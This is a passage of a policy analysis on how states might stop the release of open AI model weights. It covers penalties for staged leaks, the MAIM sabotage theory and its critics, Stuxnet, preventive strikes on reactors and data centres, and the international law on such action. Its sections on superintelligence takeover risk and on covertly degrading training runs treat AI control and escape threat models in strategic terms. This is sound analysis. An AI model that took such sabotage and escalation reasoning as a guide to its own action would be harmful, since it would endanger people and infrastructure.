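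Weight security is a common element of the twelve company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. None of the twelve companies is Chinese, although Chinese developers are the most likely to release frontier weights. A firm that plans to release a model's weights in two weeks also has little reason to guard them closely.

### What a leaker gives up

For most companies, a staged leak would be a poor substitute for publishing the weights. If Moonshot said thieves had taken K3's weights, it couldn't openly charge hosts for the model or use it to win customers for its next one. Banks and cloud companies would probably avoid the files, as many businesses avoided the leaked LLaMA weights. A firm preparing to sell shares would also have to tell investors that it had lost control of its main product, and would be defrauding them if that was false.

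Miqu is a partial exception, since the leak brought Mistral a good deal of publicity. But the model was already old, and Mistral's CEO, Arthur Mensch, used the leak to hint at a better one.

An enforcer can make staged leaks less attractive without getting better at proving them. It could forbid a developer to sell support, licences or hosting for any of its models that had leaked, and make breaking that ban an offence in itself. If this cut the gain from a staged leak from 6 to 2, even a 25% chance of proof would deter it.

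This works only on a releaser that wants users or money. An employee who believes that everyone should have the model doesn't need the credit, and neither does a government that wants to destroy a rival's commercial lead. Punishing the developer won't deter either of them unless they care what happens to the developer, but it may lead the developer to watch its employees more closely.

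## Sabotage and mutual assured AI malfunction

Penalties can't deter a government or an employee who would accept any loss to get a model released. An enforcer could instead try to sabotage the model's training so that there is no working model to release. The best-known theory of this kind of sabotage is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which was meant to address a different danger, a state that tries to dominate all the others with superhuman AI.

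### MAIM as its inventors state it

The theory comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone possessed it might invent weapons that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless. If the state lost control of the system, its rivals would also be in danger. Either way, its rivals would have a strong reason to disable the project before it was finished.

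Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds a better one. A lead of a few months might then grow so fast that nobody else could catch up.

A state that wanted to stop such a project could climb an escalation ladder, starting with mild measures and turning to harsher ones if they failed. It would begin by spying on the project, then sabotage it covertly, for example by degrading a training run so that the model turned out worse than expected. Above that on the ladder are open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against things that have nothing to do with AI. A ladder gives the target several chances to back down. It also lets the attacker find out whether the milder measures are enough, as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence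 Research Institute, wants to stop the development of superhuman AI altogether.)

Hendrycks and colleagues think that states will behave roughly like this whether or not anyone plans for it, because frontier training needs huge data centres that are hard to hide or protect. They say they are not advocating attacks but trying to make a dangerous situation more predictable. Under their proposals, governments would tell each other which projects they would attack, build data centres away from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody sabotaged an ordinary chatbot service by mistake. Governments would also limit how heavily they defended their own projects, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in a 1972 treaty so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

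Hendrycks and colleagues discuss model weights mainly in a separate chapter on nonproliferation, which is about keeping dangerous abilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. They suggest that publishing the weights of a very capable model may be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing them, because the superpower would have its own reasons to guard them, whereas publication would put them within reach of terrorists too. They propose an international agreement to address this. They do not suggest sabotaging developers who plan to publish, so using MAIM to justify such sabotage extends the theory.

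### Critics and replies

MIRI objects first that nobody knows where the red line is. AI research becomes automated gradually, so a state could advance in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. If the line is fully automated AI research, rivals might notice too late. An earlier line would catch ordinary progress, because a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research. Inspections would help, but a state has to make a believable threat to get them, and it needs the information from inspections to make that threat.

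Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), both at the Center for AI Safety, answer this and other criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. This reply is fair for governments that talk to each other regularly, but it is less reassuring for a company, which has no such channel to a foreign military and may not know that it has caused alarm.

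MIRI's second objection is that sabotage can delay a project but probably can't stop it. Developers watch a training run closely and can go back to a saved version if something goes wrong. In the war games that MIRI's author, David Abecassis, has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, add that a state threatened with sabotage might as well carry on, because giving in would also end its project and the sabotage might fail.

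Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project completely. A state that expected sabotage would have to spend money on protection, and might choose safer research methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored several warnings, its rivals would know more about its intentions and could consider stronger action. That is plausible, but the stronger action would have to threaten something other than the project itself, which is much more likely to lead to war.

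Other critics reject the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence stable and find MAIM weak or doubtful on all of them. A government can usually see a nuclear attack coming, knows who launched it and can be confident of hitting back. It may not see a secret AI project or be able to trace a cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM relies on disrupting a project before it succeeds, not on hitting back, and that the fear of disruption can deter a rival even if nobody can prove who was responsible. This answers most of the list, but not Wildeford and Delaney's further point that the target can deter sabotage by threatening retaliation. In 2018, for example, the United States declared that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

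Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that spies would be counting chips and data centres when a new algorithm may matter more. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials in January 2025 for this reason. A government could miss a real breakthrough, or mistake a new cloud service for a bid for superintelligence and attack it. If both sides feared such an attack, each would be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race itself, which they say would be dangerous even without MAIM. Even if they are right, a government that followed their advice would still have to use poor information to decide whether to attack.

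Several later writers would rather make sabotage less tempting. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other without using nuclear weapons. He also expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would justify a war. He recommends that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States spread out and protect its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour a more resilient AI industry. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores ways the United States could convince other governments that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them, including limits built into the AI systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*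 (2026) questions whether a state could eliminate a rival's AI programme at all, and describes a war between nuclear powers over one as hard to imagine.

These proposals conflict with MAIM, which depends on data centres staying vulnerable to sabotage. If governments and companies follow Mazarr's advice, sabotage will become harder for every purpose, including stopping a release.

### What Stuxnet achieved

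The best-known attempt to sabotage a strategic programme with software is Stuxnet, a computer worm (a program that copies itself from one machine to another) that security researchers discovered in 2010. It was designed to slow uranium enrichment at Iran's Natanz plant without the need to bomb it. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted it.

Natanz enriched uranium in centrifuges, tall tubes that spin uranium gas at high speed. The computers that controlled them were not connected to the internet, so the worm had to get in another way, such as on a removable drive. It then changed the speed of the centrifuges until some of them broke. The operators' screens showed normal readings throughout, so the engineers could easily have blamed faulty parts.

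In December 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet had destroyed about 1,000 of the nearly 9,000 centrifuges at the plant. That fits MIRI's figure of 11%. Iran replaced them within months.

Estimates of the delay differ widely. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration internally estimated it at 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, studied international inspectors' reports and concluded in 2013 that the worm had done little lasting harm, since Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew during the same period. Officials had reason to overrate their own operation, and the inspectors' figures can't show how fast Iran's capacity would have grown without the worm. Two years therefore looks like the upper end of the plausible range.

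The worm also spread well beyond its target. By late September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 40% of them outside Iran. Stuxnet did almost no damage to these machines because it acted only on equipment arranged like that at Natanz. But its spread helped researchers find the worm and publish how it worked, and software companies then fixed the flaws it relied on.

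Stuxnet's makers had been developing it since at least 2005, according to Symantec, and they were attacking a plant whose design changed slowly. An AI developer, by contrast, may finish a training run in two or three months and use different machines for the next one. Stuxnet also did not affect the uranium Iran had already enriched. Sabotaging a training run would likewise leave intact any finished models, which, unlike uranium, can be copied.

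### From training to release

MAIM depends on the fear that one state will have an ability no other state has. Publishing the weights removes that fear, because the enforcer can download them too. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of the theory said that stealing a rival's weights is arguably a maiming attack, since it narrows the gap between the two states. Publication also narrows the gap, for everyone who can use the model. A state that mainly fears domination should therefore welcome a rival's decision to publish. It would also learn more about the rival's progress, a point AI Frontiers makes about Chinese open models.

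*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes, however, that the largest open models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and adapt. A country with few data centres would therefore get much less out of a published frontier model than the United States would.

The remaining reason to sabotage a release is the harm that criminals, terrorists or hostile states might do with the model. The releaser's own country is also exposed to much of this harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls managing the misuse of open-weight models a shared international interest, because the risks cross borders and are irreversible. Two governments that face a common danger have more to gain from an agreement than two that each fear being dominated, which supports the remedy Hendrycks and colleagues prefer. Sabotage would make more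 sense if the other government denied the danger or thought only foreigners would suffer.

MAIM's original logic would still apply to one kind of release, that of a model that could do AI research by itself. Every state with enough chips could then start a recursion, using AI to build increasingly capable AI, and saboteurs would have many projects to watch instead of one or two.

Satellite images can show the buildings where a large training run takes place over weeks or months, but not whether the developer will publish the model. An enforcer that attacks during training will therefore hit models that would have stayed closed. Like the November rule on rented chips, such an attack may leave a firm with fewer models to publish, but it gives the firm no reason to keep one private.

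| When the attack happens | What it can damage | How the developer can recover | Likely effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training | The training run and its machines | Repair the machines and return to a saved version | Delay, or a weaker model if nobody notices |
| Between training and publication | Stored copies and the systems used to upload them | Publish from a copy kept elsewhere | A short delay, unless every copy is lost |
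| After publication | The developer's paid service and its next model | Repair its systems while others go on using the weights | None on the published model |

The delay from sabotage depends mostly on how soon the developer notices it. Suppose a developer saves its progress every day during a 90-day training run. If it notices an attack on day 60 immediately, it goes back to day 59 and loses one day, plus the time needed for repairs. If the damage began on day 40 and the developer doesn't notice until day 60, it loses 20 days. An error that the developer never finds would help the enforcer most, because the developer would publish a weaker model without knowing why. But MIRI says developers track a model's performance meticulously, so saboteurs can't count on an error going unnoticed.

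After training, the number of copies matters more than the size of the data centre. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each copy, independently of the others.

| Copies | Chance of destroying all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |

An attacker might destroy all the copies on one network together, but a single copy on a disconnected drive in a safe would more than offset that advantage. The attack would also have to succeed before the developer uploads the weights, because outsiders start copying the files immediately.

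In one respect, the threat of sabotage is better suited to deterring release than to deterring a bid for superintelligence. The RAND researchers objected that a state loses its project whether or not it gives in. But a firm that keeps its weights private can still sell access to its model. An enforcer could threaten to wreck the firm's next training run only if it published the current model, which would give the firm something to gain by complying. However, this would be deterrence by punishment, and the enforcer would have to carry out the threat after the weights were public, when sabotage could no longer undo the harm.

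### Whether a releaser would believe the threat

An enforcer can display its aircraft and still use them, but revealing secret access to a developer's computers could make that access useless. If the enforcer proved to Moonshot that it had access, Moonshot's engineers would look for the weakness and fix it. Without proof, Moonshot might think the enforcer was bluffing. The enforcer could point to past operations instead, but these would show general skill, not access to Moonshot's computers.

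*AI Security Priorities* (2026), an American research agenda, warns that governments that officially name certain AI assets as strategic to deter attacks on them could advertise the assets' value and vulnerability. Developers of open models could likewise learn from a public threat of sabotage which systems to protect.

Secrecy protects the attacker, but it can also keep the attack from deterring release. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a general fear of sabotage doesn't require proof of who did it. But a threat meant to stop a firm from publishing weights works only if the firm connects the damage with publishing. A firm whose training run fails for no obvious reason may just buy better hardware. The enforcer could privately tell the firm why it was attacked, but the firm's government might then use the message to justify retaliation.

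Retaliation is likely if the target is important. From late 2011 to 2013, hackers repeatedly disrupted the websites of American banks. American officials regarded this partly as Iran's retaliation for Stuxnet and sanctions, and in 2016 prosecutors charged seven Iranians over the attacks. China could do far more damage than Iran did. American AI companies are also tempting targets, since Hendrycks and Khoja themselves describe security at most laboratories as "remarkably lax". Nothing has so far come of Washington's July threat of sanctions, so Moonshot would have good reason to doubt that the American government would attack data centres in China over an open model. A threat to attack would be more credible if the model could help someone make a biological weapon, or if the developer were in a country that could not retaliate.

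Sabotage might also bring about the release it was meant to prevent. A developer that found an intruder in its systems could protect its work by publishing it at once, because nobody can destroy a model that thousands of people have copied. It might not have to finish training first, since a version saved near the end of a run may already have most of the final model's abilities. A state trying to build superintelligence has a similar incentive to hurry because, as Mazarr notes, finishing in time could prevent an attack. But a developer with usable weights could act faster than that state, because it would only have to upload them.

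No developer is known to have published a model early because it feared sabotage. The risk is greatest with a firm such as Moonshot that already plans to publish, and small with one whose income depends on keeping its model closed. An enforcer could reduce the risk by attacking early in training, before the developer had anything worth publishing, but that is when it would know least about how dangerous the model would be.

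## Preventive strikes against weapons programmes

An enforcer that doubts that covert sabotage will work can bomb the equipment instead. A pre-emptive strike hits an enemy who seems about to attack, for example by bombing missiles on their launch pads. A preventive strike aims to stop a danger that the attacker fears but does not expect immediately, for example by bombing a half-built reactor. An attack to stop a model release would almost always be preventive, because the harm would come later and from whoever misused the weights. Nearly all the evidence on preventive strikes comes from nuclear programmes.

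### Osirak and al-Kibar

In 1975 France agreed to supply Iraq with a research reactor, Osirak, for a site near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Israeli agents damaged the reactor core in a French port town in 1979, but France and Iraq continued the project, according to Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the unfinished reactor. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

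How much the raid achieved depends partly on how dangerous the reactor was. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) collected estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made. A sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kg, and Iraq might have needed more.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
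| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| French officials | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israeli officials | 8 kg | 7.5 months |

These figures rest on the assumption that Iraq could have diverted the plutonium unnoticed. Reiter thought that very unlikely, because one bomb would have required about 1,200 movements of radioactive rods in front of French technicians, and France could have stopped supplying fuel.

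Israel's second raid, in September 2007, destroyed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to hide evidence from inspectors, and few governments condemned the attack. Israel had first asked President Bush to bomb the site. He thought the mission would be easy but refused because attacking a sovereign country without warning "would create severe blowback". Syria did not retaliate, perhaps because Israel's silence about the raid made it easier to do nothing. Syria never rebuilt the reactor.

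### Whether the Osirak raid bought time

Iraq reacted differently. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concluded from new Iraqi sources that the Osirak raid had triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route, enriching uranium instead of making plutonium, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

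Reiter, who relied partly on memoirs by Iraqi scientists, thought that Iraq had wanted a bomb before 1981 but agreed that the raid on Osirak strengthened its commitment. He reported that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Saddam Hussein released his leading nuclear physicist from prison to work on it. Iraq stayed in the nuclear non-proliferation treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak had been destroyed while the weapons work continued elsewhere.

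Defenders of the raid argue that it usefully delayed Iraq's nuclear programme. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, argued that even a shorter delay was enough, because it left Saddam without a bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991, and inspectors dismantled his programme afterwards. *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), a CIA assessment, supports part of this argument. It called the raid a significant setback, but said it probably hadn't changed Iraq's long-term ambitions.

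Reiter replied that Iraq would not have had a bomb by 1991 anyway, because its scientists had not yet solved other problems, such as shaping the explosives. He probably has the better case about the reactor, but Pollack is right that a delay can be worthwhile if something useful happens in the meantime. In Iraq that was Saddam's invasion of Kuwait, which Israel could not have planned on. Delaying a model release has a more dependable benefit, since defenders can use the time to repair their software.

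### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, apart from one at Isfahan that inspectors had never visited, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. A leaked early American assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, but the Pentagon soon afterwards estimated a delay of up to two years.

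Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the UN Security Council on 27 October 2026 that the agency had seen no work to repair any of the bombed facilities (The Straits Times' *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026)). If so, those plants have been idle for 16 months, much longer than the leaked estimate. Iran's fear of being bombed again may explain some of the delay. The United States and Israel started a second war in late February 2026, partly to stop Iran from getting a bomb, and hit nuclear sites again. Iran may also be working somewhere the agency cannot see.

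The uranium Iran had already enriched is a bigger problem. Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. In November 2026 they still could not locate 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). Grossi has said Iran could make as many as ten bombs from it (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, 2026). He said in June that most people thought the uranium was still near the Isfahan plant. The agency doesn't know exactly where that plant is. It had planned to inspect the plant on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began.

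The strikes therefore stopped known production but left the attackers knowing less about what Iran had already produced. An attack on an AI developer could likewise destroy the data centre while the developer hid the finished weights, which are much easier to hide than 440 kg of uranium.

The attacks may also have made other states less willing to accept inspections, because a government has less reason to let inspectors in if it thinks it may be bombed anyway. Osirak was under IAEA safeguards when Israel bombed it. The states that struck Iran in 2025 would answer that inspectors had found it in breach of its obligations shortly before. Iran now argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it.

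### When strikes have delayed a programme

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective because they often missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. The peacetime finding rests on very few cases, because *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Osirak and al-Kibar.

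The same two researchers expected a strike on Iran to fail because its sites were scattered, some were probably secret, and the country had the skills to rebuild quickly. The first two reasons have held up fairly well. The third looks doubtful so far because inspectors have seen no rebuilding, though repeated attacks may explain that.

The table applies the conditions that helped earlier strikes to a developer that plans to publish a model.

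| Condition | Nuclear case | Data centre during training | Finished weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few sites | Osirak and al-Kibar were each their country's main nuclear site | Often met for a single training run | Not met, because any large drive can hold a copy |
| Scarce equipment | France did not replace Osirak | Met where the developer struggles to buy chips | Not met |
| Slow rebuilding | Iran had not visibly repaired its plants after 16 months | Probably met, unless the developer can rent chips elsewhere | Not met, because copying a backup takes hours |
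| Good intelligence | In 1991 the United States did not know about some Iraqi plants | The building is easy to find, but the developer's plans are not | Copies could be anywhere |
| Limited retaliation | Syria did not hit back | Depends on the state | Depends on the state |

A strike could therefore delay a model that is still in training but, like sabotage, could hardly stop a finished one.

Kreps and Fuhrmann also noticed that strikes worked best long before the danger was imminent, which is when international law gives them the least support. An attack on a training run would have the same drawback, because it would come before anyone could show that the model was dangerous.

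The effect of a strike also depends on the target's expertise. Braut-Hegghammer's Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, suggests that a country just starting nuclear research may give up after a strike, while one that has mastered the technology may rebuild faster and try harder. An experienced AI developer is more like the second country. Its engineers would still know how to train the model after a strike destroyed the building, and the attack may persuade their government to pay for a new one.

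### The drone attacks on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, soon after the second war began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it hosted American military work. AWS declined to comment on the claim.

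AWS groups its data centres into zones with separate power and cooling, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The drones disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates. Several banks and the delivery company Careem had disruptions, but the effects outside the region were small. The attacks also set off fire suppression systems, and the water caused some of the damage. WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) points out that data centres are hard to hide, and that the guards and fences that protect them from intruders are little use against drones.

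Two days after the attack, AWS said repairs in the Emirates were progressing. In September it said it could not restart several of the sites (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026). Some customers lost data permanently (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026). The continuing war probably slowed the repairs; Bahrain was still shooting down Iranian drones in November (JNS, *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material*, 2026).

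A few drones can evidently put a large data centre out of use for more than six months. But customers with copies in another region could switch to those, and an AI developer that expected an attack would keep a copy of its weights elsewhere. Governments are also learning from the attack. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates are considering underground data centres. These would be much harder to bomb.

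The attack also shows the risk of retaliation. After the United States and Israel bombed Iran, an American company lost data centres in two other countries. An enforcer that bombed a foreign developer would expose its own AI industry to similar attacks.

### One data centre or hundreds

A strike would do the most damage in a small state with one large data centre and no powerful ally. Even there, the enforcer would often do better to threaten the data centre's chip supply until its owner dropped the developer as a customer. Moonshot and other Chinese developers have rented chips in South-East Asia, so the owner might be a local company that also serves hospitals and banks. Bombing the data centre would hurt all its customers and mean attacking a country whose government may have had no say in the release.

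A great power with many data centres could absorb the loss of a few. Suppose a developer spreads a 90-day training run across 20 equal sites and can move work freely between them. If an enforcer destroyed one site on the first day, the run would take about 95 days, or 120 days if it destroyed five. Slow connections between sites could lengthen the delay, but the developer could shorten it by borrowing chips from less urgent work.

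Governments have considered striking the nuclear sites of larger powers but have nearly always held back. President Kennedy seriously considered attacking China's sites before its first nuclear test in 1964, and Soviet leaders considered doing the same in 1969, when China already had the bomb. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s and called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann found that fear of a wider war or of international condemnation helped stop several such plans. Iraq did fire missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, when Israel was widely believed to have nuclear weapons, but the missiles landed nowhere near it.

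This record gives Chinese developers a further reason to doubt that the United States would bomb data centres in China over an open model.

### Calls to bomb rogue data centres

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the best-known call for such strikes in *Time* magazine in March 2023. He believes that superhuman AI will kill everyone on Earth if anyone builds it with present methods. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed countries to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear attacks, but he later explained that he had meant conventional strikes by states enforcing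 a treaty.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the proposal in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They propose that the major powers ban unmonitored clusters of more than about eight of the best chips of 2024. If a country such as North Korea built a secret data centre, the other countries would first explain their fear and ask it to stop. If it refused, they would destroy the site by sabotage or conventional attack, even if it threatened nuclear retaliation.

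Both proposals target training, so a developer could not avoid a strike by promising to keep its weights private. They also assume a much greater danger than most people expect from an open model. Suppose bombing a data centre would certainly prevent a release that had a 10% chance of causing a million deaths. The strike would save 100,000 lives on average. If a nuclear war would kill 100 million people, even a 0.1% chance that the strike started one would cancel the benefit. But if the release had a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth, the strike would save 800 million lives on average and would be worth it even if war were certain. Most of the disagreement about Yudkowsky's proposal is about which of these dangers to consider.

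Other objections would apply even if he were right about the danger. A cluster of nine chips fits in two ordinary servers, so no satellite could find it, and the major powers would have to track the chips instead. Their intelligence could also be wrong, as it was when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist. The plan also needs the United States and China to agree first, because neither could safely enforce it against the other. If they agreed, they could restrain their own developers by law and would need strikes only against the few countries that stayed outside the agreement.

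## What international law allows against a state that permits release

An attack on a data centre in a state outside such an agreement would break international law unless the attackers could claim self-defence or had authorisation from the UN Security Council. Milder measures are easier to justify. A state may take unfriendly but lawful steps against another state at any time. In general, it may break its own legal obligations as a means of pressure only if the other state broke international law first. An enforcer's options therefore depend largely on whether a state breaks international law by publishing weights or letting its firms publish them.

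### Whether any rule forbids a release

International law binds a state mainly through the treaties it has joined and custom, meaning practices that states generally follow because they believe the law requires them. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, an international court held that states are generally free to do anything these rules don't forbid.

No treaty mentions model weights. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention was the first binding treaty on the risks of AI, but Druzin, Boute and Ramsden point out in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that it does not specifically address human extinction. The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closer to covering a release, because its members promise never to assist "anyone" in making chemical weapons. If tests showed that a model could guide an amateur through making nerve gas, a state that published it might be breaking that promise. But states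 also allow chemistry textbooks, and assisting someone normally implies knowing their intentions. The promise probably covers a model built to design nerve agents, but not a general model that is good at chemistry.

Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, binds every UN member. It forbids states from supporting private groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires states to control related materials and technology. A model could count as technology, but the resolution covers only items that appear in certain treaties and arrangements or on national control lists. China's draft export catalogue might strengthen the case that large models are covered by putting them on a Chinese list, though China could still choose its own controls. A developer that publishes for everybody is also not obviously supporting any particular group.

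Customary law offers broader arguments. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, fumes from a private Canadian smelter had damaged farms and forests in Washington State. The tribunal held in 1941 that no state may let fumes from its territory seriously injure another state. A dangerous release is similar because a private firm benefits while people abroad are harmed. However, the tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of injury, and the fumes caused damage without any criminal misusing them. Later rules on transboundary harm, drafted by the International Law Commission (a UN body of legal experts), cover only activities that do harm through their physical consequences, and a download doesn't obviously qualify.

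The *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 arose after two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) never established who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. States must not knowingly let others use their territory to violate the rights of other states. The case is an early example of due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps against harm it did not itself cause.

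A government that ignored test results showing a model to be dangerous would be in a similar position to Albania in the Corfu Channel case. But the mines in that case were in Albanian waters, while someone who uses published weights to attack a hospital could be in any country. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), a study of the law on cyber operations by independent experts, accepts a duty of due diligence, but most of the experts rejected a general duty to take preventive measures. Britain and Israel doubt that the duty of due diligence is binding law in cyberspace.

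Environmental law places stricter duties on states. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the ICJ held that states must use "all means reasonably available to them" to prevent environmental harm, as a University of Auckland paper explains. Druzin and colleagues argue that states have a similar duty to regulate AI to protect the right to life. They base this duty on the precautionary principle, which calls for action against grave risks before the science is certain, though they concede that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content. Their argument also leaves governments considerable choice about how to regulate. Human rights law also protects the freedom to share information across borders, so a ban on release would need its own justification.

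According to Columbia Law School, courts judge a state's due diligence objectively, using factors such as scientific knowledge, the risk of harm and relevant international standards, so a state can't decide for itself how much care is enough. But Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for when a developer may release an advanced model openly. A state that required some testing before release could therefore plausibly claim to have done its duty. An agreed testing standard, even a voluntary one, would make that claim easier to check.

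Governments have also done little to suggest that they consider release unlawful. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, the US government's voluntary review apparently exempts both American and Chinese open models. The Chinese government plans to approve most open releases.

No current rule of international law clearly forbids a state from permitting the release of AI weights. The case against a state would be strongest if its government knew that a model gave real help with biological weapons and still let a firm release it. Even then, a court would have little precedent to follow. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) finds the law on responsibility and compensation for cross-border AI harm underdeveloped.

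### Unfriendly but lawful measures

Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks no international obligation. An enforcer can expel diplomats, refuse visas, end voluntary aid, stop sharing research or keep a foreign model out of its government offices. It doesn't have to prove that the other state did anything wrong. Retorsion suits deterrence because the enforcer can announce the penalty in advance and promise to drop it if the weights stay private.

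In 1986, in a case brought by Nicaragua, the ICJ refused to treat American economic pressure as a breach of the customary ban on intervention. But it found that the trade embargo broke a friendship treaty between the two countries. A state that wants to enforce a ban on release therefore has to check its treaty commitments before it cuts off trade.

It is less clear whether freezing a foreign firm's property counts as retorsion. A freeze can breach an investment treaty, though the United States and China have no such treaty with each other. Many developing countries also regard economic sanctions as unlawful unless the Security Council has approved them. The United States rejects that view, but its domestic sanctions laws don't settle whether a freeze is lawful under international law.

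### Countermeasures against a finished act

A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful but that international law permits in response to another state's prior wrong. For example, a state might suspend landing rights it had promised in an aviation treaty. The main rules are in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as customary law. The UN General Assembly only took note of them and commended them to governments (Tams 2002).

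Article 22 excuses a countermeasure only if it meets the conditions in Articles 49 to 54:

- The target must be a state that has committed a wrong, and the aim must be to make it stop or repair the damage.
- The measure may not involve force or violate basic human rights.
- It must be "commensurate with the injury suffered".
- The injured state must first ask the other to comply and must offer to negotiate, though it may act urgently to protect its rights.
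- It must end the measure once the other state complies.

Even if a release were unlawful, it would fit the conditions for countermeasures badly. Once the weights are public, the state can't comply by withdrawing them, and a measure meant only to punish is not a countermeasure. The enforcer could still demand compensation, a promise not to repeat the act, or help for the victims. It could also argue that the wrong continues as long as the state lets a national website host the files, though removing them would achieve little by then.

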